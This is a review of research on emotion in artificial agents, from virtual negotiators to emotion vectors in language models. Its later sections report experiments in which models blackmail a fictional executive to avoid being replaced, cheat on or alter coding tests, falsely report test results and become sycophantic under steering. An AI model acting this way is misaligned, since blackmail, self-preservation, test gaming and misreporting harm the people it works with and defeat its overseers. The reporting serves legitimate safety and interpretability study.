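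The other three experiments tested whether beliefs about Ethan's appraisals explain the effect. The third and fourth used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In the third, 145 students played 15 rounds and rated how well the outcome suited Ethan and whom he blamed before they chose their next move. After mutual cooperation, joy and regret affected that move through how well the outcome seemed to suit him. After exploitation, regret affected it through how much he seemed to blame himself. But answering questions about Ethan's thoughts just before each decision may have prompted the students to reason this way.

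The fourth experiment tested anger and sadness as well, across all four outcomes of the game, with 1,256 people. When Ethan looked angry after the participant exploited him, beliefs about his appraisals lowered expected cooperation by about 0.84 points, and about two thirds of that drop came from the belief that he blamed the participant. In the fifth experiment, 426 people read Ethan's appraisals instead of seeing his face, and their expectations followed a similar pattern. This is stronger evidence than the statistical analysis alone because the experimenters directly changed what people believed about his appraisals, the proposed step between his expression and their expectations.

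The main alternative explanation is that people catch the emotions they see and act on their own feelings. De Melo and colleagues consider this ruled out where beliefs about Ethan accounted for the whole effect, but they did not measure participants' own emotions and recommend doing so in other tasks. Three of the five experiments also asked about an imagined round, so they measured what people expected rather than what they would do with something at stake.

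### Anger in a negotiation

Emotional displays can also lead people to make concessions. In *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations* (2004), Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead found that people concede more to an angry opponent than to a happy one, because they use the emotion to infer how much the opponent is willing to concede. In *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents* (2011), de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch repeated the test with opponents that participants knew were computer agents.

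Each participant sold mobile phones and negotiated the price, warranty and service contract. The best possible deal was worth 760 points. The agent made everyone the same six offers, whose value to the participant rose from 110 to 285 points. After the first, third and fifth counteroffers, it showed anger, happiness or no emotion, through either a face or typed sentences. The analysis included the 126 of 150 participants who had not reached a deal before the sixth round.

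Between their first and last offers, participants lowered their demands by an average of 151 points with the angry agent, 100 with the neutral one and 48 with the happy one. Only the difference between the angry and happy agents was statistically significant. Expressing emotion in text was again about as effective as showing it on a face.

These concessions came at the participant's expense, whereas cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma benefited both players. De Melo and colleagues point out that people often deal with the same negotiator again and may want to keep a good relationship, which is a reason not to make such an agent permanently angry. Participants in their experiment negotiated only once and could not choose a more pleasant opponent.

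### Whether people think a human is behind the face

Most of these displays would be poor evidence if people thought a programmer had scheduled them. Suppose a participant thinks a partner is equally likely to be cooperative or competitive, and expects 80 percent of cooperative partners and 20 percent of competitive ones to smile after mutual cooperation (illustrative figures). A smile then raises the probability that the partner is cooperative from 50 to 80 percent. If the participant thinks the partner is programmed to smile in either case, the probability should stay at 50 percent. *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* (2025) proposes a formal model of this kind for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which people infer how much a partner cares about others' outcomes from both decisions and expressions.

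In 2013 de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, in *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions*, told some participants that they faced a computer program and others that another participant controlled the character. In fact, everyone played against the same program. The analysis included 84 people in a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma and 72 in the phone negotiation:

| Task | Display | Told it was a computer | Told it was a person |
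|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma, rounds with cooperation | Cooperative | 64% | 73% |
| | Competitive | 54% | 55% |
| Negotiation, points conceded | Angry | 167 | 287 |
| | Neutral | 157 | 102 |

The displays had a significant effect only when participants believed they faced a person. The effect size was then 0.33 in the dilemma and 0.50 in the negotiation, compared with 0.18 and 0.03 when participants were told they faced a computer.

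The evidence that this belief mattered is much stronger for the negotiation than for the dilemma. De Melo and colleagues analyzed the two groups separately, and a significant result in one group but not the other does not show that the effects differ. A rough calculation from their averages and standard deviations suggests that chance could easily explain the difference between the groups in the dilemma, but probably not in the negotiation.

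The 2013 negotiation results are compatible with those from 2011, when people knew that they faced a computer. Neither experiment found a significant difference between an angry computer and a neutral one, and the 2013 experiment had no happy computer. To explain the apparent contradiction, De Melo and colleagues suggest that the earlier agents' status was ambiguous, although their 2011 paper reports explicit instructions.

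A larger study, *Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing* (de Melo, Khooshabeh et al., 2018), supports the main effect of the displays. Its 281 participants each faced 18 opponents, half of them supposedly controlled by humans. The software made the participant's first two choices with each opponent, so that everyone saw the relevant displays, and the participant chose freely in the third round. People cooperated most with opponents that showed cooperative emotions, less with neutral ones and least with competitive ones. The first experiment had no neutral opponent for comparison.

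Participants cooperated more with supposed humans than with computers when the emotional displays were cooperative or neutral, but equally little with both when the displays were competitive. They also cooperated more when the payoffs were laid out to emphasize cooperation rather than exploitation, even though the points were identical. The displays had a larger effect than the layout, explaining about 6 percent of the variation left after other factors, compared with about 3 percent for the layout.

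### Robots and language models

Displays can also improve people's opinion of a robot that performs worse. *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions* (Broekens and Chetouani, 2021) describes an experiment with three robot assistants. One worked efficiently without communicating, while the other two made a mistake and tried to correct it, one silently and the other expressively. People preferred the expressive robot to the efficient one. This preference is useful if the robot's expression helps people understand an error, but it means a robot's popularity is a poor measure of how well it works.

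Language models can express fitting regret or delight in almost any conversation, without a face or an emotion module. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologized so routinely in the Prisoner's Dilemma that their apologies carried little information, but people may still respond to them. De Melo and colleagues asked which abilities an agent needs before people treat it like a human in such games. If fluent conversation is one of them, today's models may influence people more than agents identified as computers did in 2013, when the effects were weak.

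### Why a scripted face is enough

De Melo and colleagues specified Ethan's displays in a table with one entry for each of the four outcomes. A program could look up the outcome and play the matching animation without storing goals, estimating probabilities or computing joy. The angry negotiator was even simpler, showing anger at set times however good the participant's offer was. Participants could see only the display, so an emotion module could have affected them only by changing what appeared on the screen. Children likewise felt sorry for the victim in the scripted version of FearNot!.

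*Computationally Modeling Human Emotion*, an overview by EMA's designers, describes the agents in the reverse appraisal games as driven by EMA. But the experimental papers define the displays by fixed rules, so any program that followed those rules would have produced the same results. An emotion module might be useful in a long conversation or an open-ended task, where nobody could list every outcome in advance. An experimenter could test this by comparing the module with a large set of scripted reactions in situations that the designers of both had not foreseen.

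Broekens and Chetouani offer a better reason to connect a display to something inside the agent. They propose that a learning robot should express emotions based on its temporal difference error, the surprise term in the Q-learning formula. Because the display would depend on the robot's learning, a person teaching the robot could see when something had gone better or worse than the robot had predicted. The robot would need no separate emotion module, since it already computes the error to learn.

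### The affect dilemma

If people respond to emotional displays this readily, designers have to decide whether agents should display emotion at all. Scheutz argues in *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents* (2012) that every option can cause harm. Suppose a medical robot helps an elderly woman out of bed and she shows pain. The robot can do its job without reacting, but she may conclude that it does not care, because people interpret a missing expression as indifference.

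The robot could instead display sympathy that it does not have. This may confuse or upset her if the display is wrong, but even a correct display may lead her to become attached to a machine that has no attachment to her. The machine or whoever controls it can exploit this. Scheutz, in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, gives the example of a hacker who takes over a personal robot and uses the owner's trust in it to sell products. Beavers and Slattery (2017), in *On the Moral Implications and Restrictions Surrounding Affective Computing*, consider simulated emotion necessary for full interaction with people, but also a deception that people will find hard to keep in mind.

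The experiments with virtual agents support parts of both concerns. People cooperated less with neutral opponents than with those that had friendly displays, so leaving emotion out can have a drawback, although losing some cooperation in a game is much milder than feeling neglected by a caregiver. The negotiations show that a scripted display can lead people to give up points. Telling people that they face a machine may protect them, as it seemed to do in 2013, but in 2011 people who had been told this still conceded three times as much to an angry agent as to a happy one. None of these games lasted long enough to test attachment, which may develop over months and persist even when people know the robot is a machine.

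Scheutz proposes developing machines with genuine affect, so that emotional bonds can go both ways. He accepts that such machines might suffer and considers this the lesser evil. He hopes a robot would be less likely to exploit its owner if it could feel bad about doing so. But people with genuine feelings also manipulate each other, and Scheutz grants that affect is neither necessary nor sufficient for ethical decisions. Genuine guilt would not reliably stop the hacker either, since someone who controls the robot's software could turn the guilt off. A designer could address that threat more directly by securing the robot against intruders and preventing it from recommending products.

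## How the field tested its own claims

Many of the experiments so far lacked a baseline that could have shown whether emotion improved an agent's behavior. Some researchers had noticed the problem by 2004, when a paper in the *AISB2004 Affective proceedings* said that the importance of emotion to intelligence was hard to prove without quantitative methods. The paper suggested a competition between agents built on different theories of emotion as one possible test.

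Scheutz (2004), in *How to Determine the Utility of Emotions*, complained that researchers typically did not check whether the emotional states they built were useful. He proposed a method with four steps:

1. Define the emotion by what an agent's architecture must be able to do to have it.
2. Build an agent with that emotion for a task with a measurable score.
3. Test it under many settings of the agent and the environment, then do the same with agents that lack the emotion.
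4. Compare the scores, taking the cost of computation into account.

The last step matters because a crude emotional agent may do slightly worse than a careful planner but need far less computing power. Suppose an emotional forager collects 90 units of food and uses 10 on computation, while a planner collects 100 and uses 40. The emotional agent keeps 80 units and the planner keeps 60. If computation used a quarter as much food, the planner would lead by 90 to 87.5. Scheutz reports that emotional control did much better than sophisticated planning in several foraging and survival tasks once he counted the resources used for planning, but such a result depends on how much computation uses.

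Scheutz demonstrated the method with agents that searched for food and water. Some had an "anger" value that rose when they touched other agents and made them more likely to fight. At the best settings, these agents survived more often than the others. The p-value was just under 0.09, above his own threshold of 0.05, but he concluded that anger was useful for survival. A counter of recent collisions could have served the same purpose.

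### Fifty-two papers on emotion and learning

The fullest evidence on how researchers tested such agents comes from the 2017 survey by Moerland and colleagues, who tried to include every paper that combined emotion with reinforcement learning. Their tables group the 52 papers into 44 systems. In ten of these, the emotion had no effect on what the agent learned or which actions it chose, although two of the ten expressed it through a face, voice or gestures. The original paper on another system did not make the emotion's function clear.

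Researchers also disagreed about what counted as success. Some wanted faster or better learning, some wanted emotions that rose and fell as psychologists would expect, and some wanted people to respond well to the agent. The survey reports results for Gadanho's controllers together, which leaves 43 entries:

| What the researchers evaluated | Entries |
|---|---|
| Learning only | 22 |
| Realistic emotions only | 11 |
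| Human reactions only | 3 |
| More than one of these | 4 |
| No results on emotion | 3 |

Learning was a criterion in 26 entries, and in 20 of those the main result was a comparison with another agent or another version of the same agent. The emotional agent did better in 19 of the 20 comparisons, though in two of those it also did worse on a second measure. One robot had fewer collisions but took longer to travel, and another reached its goal more often but needed more steps.

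The exception was a study by Hogewoning, Broekens and others that combined two earlier methods of using emotion to control exploration. The combination did no better than the original methods. The study was also one of only two entries whose main result compared an emotion model with someone else's.

Moerland and colleagues conclude that emotions may be a useful inspiration for improving learning. Fifteen of the 43 entries used grid worlds. The record of 19 out of 20 is weaker evidence than it looks, because most researchers designed both the agent and the world it was tested in. Researchers who adjust both until the agent works may end up with a world that suits it, and they may never publish their failed attempts. Borrowed test scenarios would have guarded against this, but Moerland and colleagues found none, even from mainstream reinforcement learning.

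They also point out an unfair advantage in two well-known experiments, one by Marinier and Laird and one by Sequeira and colleagues. In both, the emotional agent had an estimate of its distance from the goal that the baseline lacked. Sequeira's version computed the relevance of a situation as

relevance = 1 / (1 + estimated distance to the goal)

Relevance rises from 0.2 when the goal is four steps away to 0.5 when it is one step away, so the reward guides the agent toward the goal, as conduciveness did in Soar.

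Few of these experiments addressed how agents treat others or whether they keep their goals. Only two entries list more cooperation between agents as a main result, and none lists persistence with an assigned goal under pressure. The closest result came from a robot that used frustration to switch targets when obstacles blocked its way, which helped it escape deadlocks.

### Why replication was difficult

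Many papers left out details that another team would have needed to reproduce the work. Moerland and colleagues mention one that used fuzzy logic, a method for reasoning with degrees of truth, to derive emotions from bodily needs but did not explain the rules. Two others did not specify how their agents' emotions arose.

Even complete descriptions would have been hard to compare, because researchers used the same word for different quantities. One robot computed anger when it was hungry, "homesick" and full of energy. Another agent computed it when its rewards were falling, and a third when it cooperated while others defected. An experiment showing that anger helped one of these agents would therefore be little evidence about the other two.

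Moerland and colleagues noticed that some researchers studying human reactions reported only a subset of the questions they had asked. If a questionnaire has 20 independent questions and the emotion module has no effect, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one answer will differ significantly at the usual 5 percent level. Reporting only that question would wrongly suggest that the module has an effect.

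Moerland and colleagues recommend testing claims about learning against a baseline, claims about realistic emotions against psychological theory or, ideally, human data, and claims about interaction usually with a questionnaire. They also praise a 2015 robot navigation system by Williams and others, who trained two internal signals to improve navigation and named them only afterwards. They called one "happy" because it responded to progress and made the robot faster, and the other "fear" because it responded to pain and novelty and slowed the robot down. Training the signals before naming them makes it harder to mistake an emotion label for an explanation of the robot's behavior.

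### Believable behavior without emotion categories

Testing believability is different from testing whether a program finds the shortest route, because there is no correct answer to compare with. *An Evaluation of the COR-E Computational Model for Affective Behaviors* (Campano, Sabouret and colleagues, 2013) tested whether agents could seem emotional without any emotion variables. COR-E is based on a psychological theory that people try to protect their resources and acquire new ones. These resources can be material or psychological, such as reputation.

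The agents in the test stood in line for tickets. Each ranked three resources by importance: its place in the line, its reputation and its health. Protecting a resource took priority over acquiring one. Three out of four agents valued reputation above a better place, so they never pushed in. The fourth sometimes did, and the agent it passed could protest, protest violently or threaten to punch it, although nothing in the program represented anger.

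The researchers showed eleven 40-second clips to 113 people, who rated how believable the behavior was from 1 to 7. The table gives the most informative results:

| Clip | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Agents only waited their turn | 6.28 |
| Full model, three clips | 5.08, 5.28 and 6.01 |
| Agents pushed in but nobody protested | 3.41 |
| Agents had no reputation to lose | 3.22 |
| Agents had random preferences | 2.90 |

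Between 72 and 92 percent of participants connected the behavior in clips of the full COR-E model with emotions, most often anger. Campano and colleagues acknowledge that the word "protests", which appeared on the screen, may have suggested anger. Still, the result shows that people can see emotion in an agent whose program contains no emotion category. The test compared COR-E only with reduced versions of itself, so it could not show whether COR-E was more believable than a model with explicit emotions.

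Participants found the agents that just waited in line the most believable, though only 19 percent saw emotion in them. In another set of clips, participants rated an agent's reactions as more believable when its protests escalated quickly (4.95) than when they stayed mild (3.54). Believability is a poor guide to whether an agent treats others well, since it can rise when the agent becomes more threatening.

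### Communities, funding and the case for other goals

Comparisons were lacking partly because research on emotion in learning agents was split between two communities. Machine learning researchers had methods for testing performance, while affective modelers knew the psychology, and Moerland and colleagues found no framework connecting the two fields. The two groups sometimes developed similar ideas, such as rewards for novelty, under different names.

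Funding and applications also directed research toward other questions. EMA was built for military training and FearNot! for schools, while COR-E received money from the City of Paris, regional governments and a French industrial competitiveness program. A training project needs a convincing sergeant, and a game needs characters that hold a player's attention. Neither requires knowing whether a plain rule would produce the same behavior, so there was probably little money to test this.

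Marsella and colleagues observed in 2010 that most teams built new models from psychological theories instead of extending earlier programs, and that they rarely compared their models. To make a comparison, a team has to rebuild a rival's system, often from an incomplete description, and it may find that its own emotion module adds nothing. Gadanho's ablations, which tested a system with parts removed, were an exception.

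Much of this research had legitimate aims other than better behavior. *The architectural basis of affective states and processes* (Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz, 2005) distinguishes researchers who want to understand natural phenomena from those who want to make useful artifacts, including entertaining characters. Ruth Aylett's web page *Agents and affective systems* describes affective architectures as scientifically interesting in themselves, as a form of cognitive modeling.

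Marsella and colleagues give an example of how programming a theory can help psychology. Appraisal theories often link anger to blame but do not explain in detail how a person decides who is to blame. A programmer has to specify that process, which exposes gaps in the theory. Judged by its value to psychology, EMA's match with the coping questionnaire was a success.

Marsella and colleagues also proposed comparing such complicated models by testing one component at a time. Their main example was the Battleship experiment, which tested formulas for emotional intensity from eight models, including those behind FearNot! and EMA. It showed that the formulas could be compared directly, but it measured them by their similarity to people. These defenses justify building emotional agents for theater, training or psychology, but they do not support claims that emotion makes an agent more capable,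 kinder or more reliable.

### Tests since 2025

*Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 298 studies selected from an initial 2,500. Only about a quarter concerned how emotions arise in an agent and influence its thinking. Most of the others were about recognizing people's emotions or producing emotional text, speech and faces. The review's list of remaining problems includes ambiguous data, difficulty in computing appraisals and models that do not scale well.

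*Artificial Emotion* (2025) reviews emotion as a learning signal and describes emotion-like behavior as emerging when agents learn from environmental feedback. If the definition is that broad, a robot that learns to avoid walls already has something like fear, so researchers will have difficulty finding an emotionless learner to compare it with.

Shared tests and replication have become more common with language models, but they often don't measure how an emotion architecture affects behavior. *Shachi* (2025) reproduced EmotionBench, which asks models to rate their emotions before and after they read about a situation, by running GPT-3.5-turbo and comparing the scores with those from the original code. EmotionBench measures what a model reports about itself, not how it behaves. *RLVER* (2025) used a shared benchmark for emotional support conversations called SAGE. SAGE bases its score on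 a simulated user's emotions, so a model can do well without an emotion module of its own.

Ablations have also become easier to find, and their results are mixed. In *EmoLLM* (2026), removing a structured appraisal step lowered scores for emotional state and empathic appropriateness on four datasets. In *Sentipolis* (2026), a language model ran simulated characters whose emotions persisted in memory and faded over time, and another language model judged their behavior. Cutting the link between emotion and memory lowered the continuity score by 1.72 points, but removing any of the four emotional components raised the scores for empathy and for following social rules. The researchers attribute this to characters putting emotionally important matters ahead of norms.

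*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) tested a system that helps users complete tasks. Training it to recognize the user's emotion and choose an emotional tone raised its success rate only from 54.4 to 54.7 percent. Adding a reward for positive sentiment alone produced the best sentiment score in the ablation but cut the success rate to 49.0 percent. Rewarding both sentiment and task success gave the highest success rate.

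*Emotion2Skill* (2026) comes closest to the kind of test Scheutz had asked for. It uses emotion signals from inside a language model to choose which skill an agent should apply, and tests the agent on two shared benchmarks, WebShop (shopping in a simulated online store) and ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). Replacing the learned encoding of these signals with plain emotion labels lowered performance by 8.3 percentage points on WebShop and 11.7 on ALFWorld. As another control, the researchers shuffled the signals between training situations. This kept the values but broke their connection to what was happening. The results supported using signals that match the situation, but the researchers leave open whether other information from inside the model would work equally well. They could test this by training the same skill selector on an equally large set of internal signals chosen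 without reference to emotion.

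## Emotion in language models: learned representations and added modules

Most systems in this history have an emotion module that a designer wrote. Language models such as Claude and GPT acquire something similar without anyone designing it, because they learn by predicting human writing, and what people write next often depends on how they feel.

In April 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues located representations of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then altered them to see whether the model's behavior changed. They call what they found "functional emotions" and stress that the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

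### Finding emotions inside a model

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. An emotion vector is a direction in these numbers that corresponds to an emotion concept. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted vectors for 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate":

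1. They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences that emotion.
2. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token on, when the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions.
4. They removed the main patterns of variation that also occur in emotionally neutral text.

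Suppose a layer had only two activations. If the "desperate" stories average (5, 2) and the stories for all emotions average (3, 2), the "desperate" vector is the difference, (2, 0). A new passage then scores high on desperation if its first activation is high, whatever the second is.

In one test, a user told the model how much Tylenol they had taken, and only the dose varied between messages. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that as the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. In a pattern familiar from psychology, the vectors differ most along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and their positions on it correlate at 0.81 with people's ratings. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because much simpler language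 software might produce a similar pattern. The pattern alone doesn't show that the vectors affect what the model does.

### Steering and preferences

Researchers test cause and effect by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs. They usually express the strength as a fraction of the activations' typical length. If that length is 100 at a given layer, steering at a strength of 0.5 adds a vector of length 50. Subtracting the vector should have the opposite effect.

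Sofroniew and colleagues first applied this to preferences. They asked Claude to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then steered the model while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that was chosen over an alternative half the time would be chosen about 77 percent of the time after gaining 212 points and about 15 percent after losing 303.

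Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering with each vector closely matched that emotion's earlier correlation with the model's preferences. This is good evidence that the vectors can influence choices. But the model was only choosing between the letters A and B, with nothing at stake, so the result doesn't show what it would do or give up to get its preferred activity.

Steering also can't show how much a vector contributes to ordinary behavior. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes a later experiment by Gilg and others in which steering with a "preference vector" controlled which tasks a model chose, but removing the vector left the model's natural choices essentially unchanged.

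### Blackmail and cheating

The misconduct tests bear more directly on how an agent treats others. In one, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An agent that refrains from blackmail gives up a chance to avoid being replaced. An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs, though the released model rarely does so.

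The "desperate" vector became more active as the model considered how little time it had left and decided on blackmail. Steering with this vector raised the blackmail rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 72 percent when the researchers increased "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to zero when they did the reverse. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) also gives 72 percent but attributes it to steering toward desperation, without mentioning "calm".

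The same two vectors affected cheating. The model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but it could not pass them all without cheating. The "desperate" vector grew more active with each failure, peaked when the model considered a cheat, and subsided once the cheat had passed the tests. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, steering toward desperation raised the cheating rate from 5 to 70 percent. Steering toward "calm" again had the opposite effect.

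These are large changes in the agent's own conduct. However, they don't follow a simple rule that pleasant emotions improve behavior and unpleasant ones make it worse:

- **Anger** increased blackmail at moderate strength. At high strength, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its own leverage.
- **Nervousness** seems to have worked as a restraint, since reducing it made blackmail more common.
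- **Happiness and sadness** both reduced blackmail, according to a passage that Williams quotes from the full study.

The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that activating the pleasant emotions "happy", "loving" and "calm" led to sycophancy, in which a model agrees with people when it shouldn't. A designer who turned up "calm" to prevent blackmail might therefore get an assistant that is less likely to correct its user.

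Desperation didn't always show in the model's writing. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated more often and wrote outbursts in capital letters. When they increased "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. Someone who monitored only the text for signs of distress would have missed those cases.

### Tests in other models

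Other groups soon looked for emotion vectors in models that anyone can download. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method from its published description because Anthropic had not released the code. In two small models, the main axis again ran from unpleasant to pleasant, and its correlations with human ratings were as high as 0.76 and 0.83. The second axis, which runs from low to high intensity, depended heavily on which model had written the stories. In *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a different method and found both axes.

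Neither result shows that emotions change misconduct in those models, and van der Ben and colleagues did no steering. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behavior in models of every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. But Anthropic's extraction method, when applied to these models' raw activations, failed to arrange emotions from unpleasant to pleasant.

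In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested the cheating result more closely in three open models. They suspected that cheating depends less on an emotion than on a general sense that the task is going badly. They had the models write stories about everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak, that went either well or badly. The stories contained no cheating and no emotional words. They call the difference in activations between the two kinds of story the "task badness" vector.

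They then gave the model Qwen3.6-27B a coding task whose tests contradicted each other. The instructions told it not to change the tests, but without steering it changed them in 97 percent of runs. The table shows what happened when the researchers subtracted various vectors at a strength of 0.25:

| Vector subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None, or a random vector | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
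| "This task is impossible" | 80% |
| "This task is hard but progressing" | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Task badness, emotional part only | 33% |
| Task badness, remaining part only | 70% |

The result for desperation supports Anthropic's finding, although nostalgia, which has no obvious connection to the task, also had an effect of 14 percentage points, compared with 33 for desperation. The last two rows help show whether a plain mechanism would work as well as an emotion. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split task badness into a part that 53 emotion vectors could account for and a remainder. The emotional part, a blend that includes feeling desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated, had the larger effect. This is some of the best evidence in the history of emotion architectures that emotional content, and not just information about the task, influences an agent's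 behavior. But the figures come from a single coding task, and the remainder may contain material unrelated to the task, which would make it look weaker than it is.

Subtracting more of the vector reduced cheating further, to 10 percent at a strength of 0.375 and to zero at 0.5. But in 13 of 20 runs at 0.5, the model repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even right after receiving a message that it had failed. This is much like wishful thinking in EMA, where an agent feels better by changing its estimate of the situation. In the runs without cheating at 0.25, the model nearly always recognized that the tests contradicted each other. But it kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the limit, although it should have reported that the task was impossible and stopped.

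The vector was also informative without steering. Over the ten turns before Qwen cheated, its task badness rose from about 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the activations' size, then fell to 0.8 percent by the end of the run. It stayed high in runs where Qwen kept failing honestly. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues worry that training that rewards such cheats could strengthen the link between mounting pressure and cheating. The natural rise was only about a tenth as large as the steering that produced the strongest usable effects, so it probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without steering.

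In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the task badness vector cut cheating from 18.7 to 4.0 percent, but adding it did not increase cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, adding the vector raised cheating from 42 to 56 percent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to as little as 20 percent. On another task, where Gemma could copy a competitor's work, neither the task badness vector nor the desperation vector had any effect. The instructions did not make clear whether copying was forbidden, so these states may affect cheating only when a model recognizes that it is cheating.

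Jhaveri and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect of desperation in an older model, Gemma 3 27B. Steering the model toward desperation lowered misconduct by 4 percentage points, about as much as steering it with a random vector. They consider this weak evidence against a causal role because they steered only weakly.

Steering can also produce behavior a model would not otherwise show. *The Pain Axis* (2026) describes a "pain" vector that changed the text of all 25 models tested. Jhaveri and colleagues report that steering with this vector raised the rate of harmful choices from 0–4 percent to 25–75 percent, even when the harmful option offered the model nothing. Situations that activated the vector without steering never led the model to choose that option.

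### Emotion concepts or emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mainly represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text. While Claude reads a frightened message, they can reflect the user's fear, and just before it replies, they reflect the tone of the reply. In a set of messages for which these emotions should differ, the vectors' values at the end of the message and at the start of the reply had a correlation of only 0.11. When Claude writes a story, the vectors represent the character's emotion. The model can still track an emotion through a conversation by referring back to earlier text, but the researchers found no lasting mood in its activations.

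The model uses the same representations for its own role, the user and fictional characters. Williams considers this a reason to doubt that the vectors are like human pleasure or pain, because a person in pain is in a different state from an actor who portrays pain. Williams also points out that the study included no steering along the general axis from unpleasant to pleasant, so it didn't establish that this axis motivates the model to seek or avoid anything.

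The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross argue that emotions interpret a situation in light of a person's concerns, as in appraisal theory, and also reorganize how the person thinks and acts. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to flee. Goldenberg and Gross find partial evidence of the first function in Claude, but no narrowing of attention or lasting shift in motivation. In their view, the model has learned to represent emotion concepts, but this does not amount to functional emotion.

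These objections don't undermine the blackmail and cheating results, because a vector can change behavior whether or not it deserves the name "emotion". But they matter to anyone who hopes to build on the vectors. An assistant that is calm in one sentence may use the same vector to write a panicked character in the next. The pressure that built up over ten turns in Qwen may not have been a lasting state either, because the record of failed tests stayed in the model's context and the model may have recomputed the state at every turn.

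### Adding emotion through prompts

Designers can also add an emotion module to a language model, much as they once did with planning agents. *An Appraisal-Based Chain-Of-Emotion Architecture for Affective Language Model Game Agents* (Croissant, Schofield and colleagues, 2023) adds one to GPT-3.5, a model that is now far out of date. Before each reply, the program has the model briefly describe how the character feels and why, stores the answer in the character's memory, and includes all the stored emotions in the prompt for the reply. Because the model does the appraising, the designer doesn't have to write rules for every event.

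The first test of appraisal used 42 multiple-choice questions about what a person in a given situation would feel. GPT-3.5 answered 24 correctly when it saw each question separately, 31 when it also saw its earlier answers, and 35 when it appraised each situation before answering. Only the last gain, of four questions, involved appraisal, and it could be due to chance.

Then 30 people played a game in which they had to break up with a character in a café. Each played against a version without memory, a version with memory and the full chain-of-emotion version. The versions differed significantly on 3 of 12 ratings. Players found the chain-of-emotion character's reactions more natural (5.71, against 4.89 with memory alone and 4.43 without memory) and thought it was more sensitive to others' feelings. They also thought it reacted more to what they wrote, though on this rating the difference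 was clear only against the version without memory. They did not find it significantly warmer or more competent.

The experiment measured players' impressions, not how the character treated anyone, because the character could only talk. Comparing the chain-of-emotion version with the memory version is a useful ablation, but the chain-of-emotion version also had an extra step for processing the conversation. A fairer comparison would use a version that describes the situation before each reply without mentioning feelings.

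A simpler method is to tell the model that it has an emotion. *Framing the Game* (2025), a study of how context affects language models' decisions, summarizes experiments in which Mozikov and others changed only the emotional wording of the prompts for four well-known games. GPT-3.5 responded much as people with those emotions do, especially in bargaining games. GPT-4 played more rationally, except when the prompt told it that it was angry. The exception matters because an opponent in a negotiation may well try to provoke an agent. It also suggests that greater capability does not necessarily make a model immune to emotional prompts, although both models are old.

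*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) extends the question to agents that make a series of decisions, and reports that emotional context can alter parts of their behavior even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. *EmoDistill* (2026) treats emotion as a skill and trains a separate component to select emotions for an agent in adversarial negotiations. This component is an emotion module in the older sense, but it may not benefit the other party even if it helps the agent bargain, as de Melo's angry negotiator showed.

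These prompts, like the guilt messages in Mohammadi and Yavari's survival game, need a neutral comparison. For an angry negotiator, the comparison could be a prompt that recommends the same behavior without mentioning emotion, such as "reject any offer below half".

### Steering compared with a stable emotion system

An emotion system has to respond to events. In FAtiMA, the designer decides what makes a character afraid, how strong the fear must be to count, and how quickly it fades. Steering has no such rules. The experimenter chooses a vector and a strength, and both stay the same whatever happens. If the experimenter adds "calm", it is applied both when a test fails and when a user describes an overdose. The experiments therefore identify states that can change behavior, but they don't test whether a model enters the right state at the right time and leaves it again. *Functional Emotion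 Without Character* (2026) draws a similar distinction between emotional organization, which it accepts current models have to a limited extent, and a lasting emotional character.

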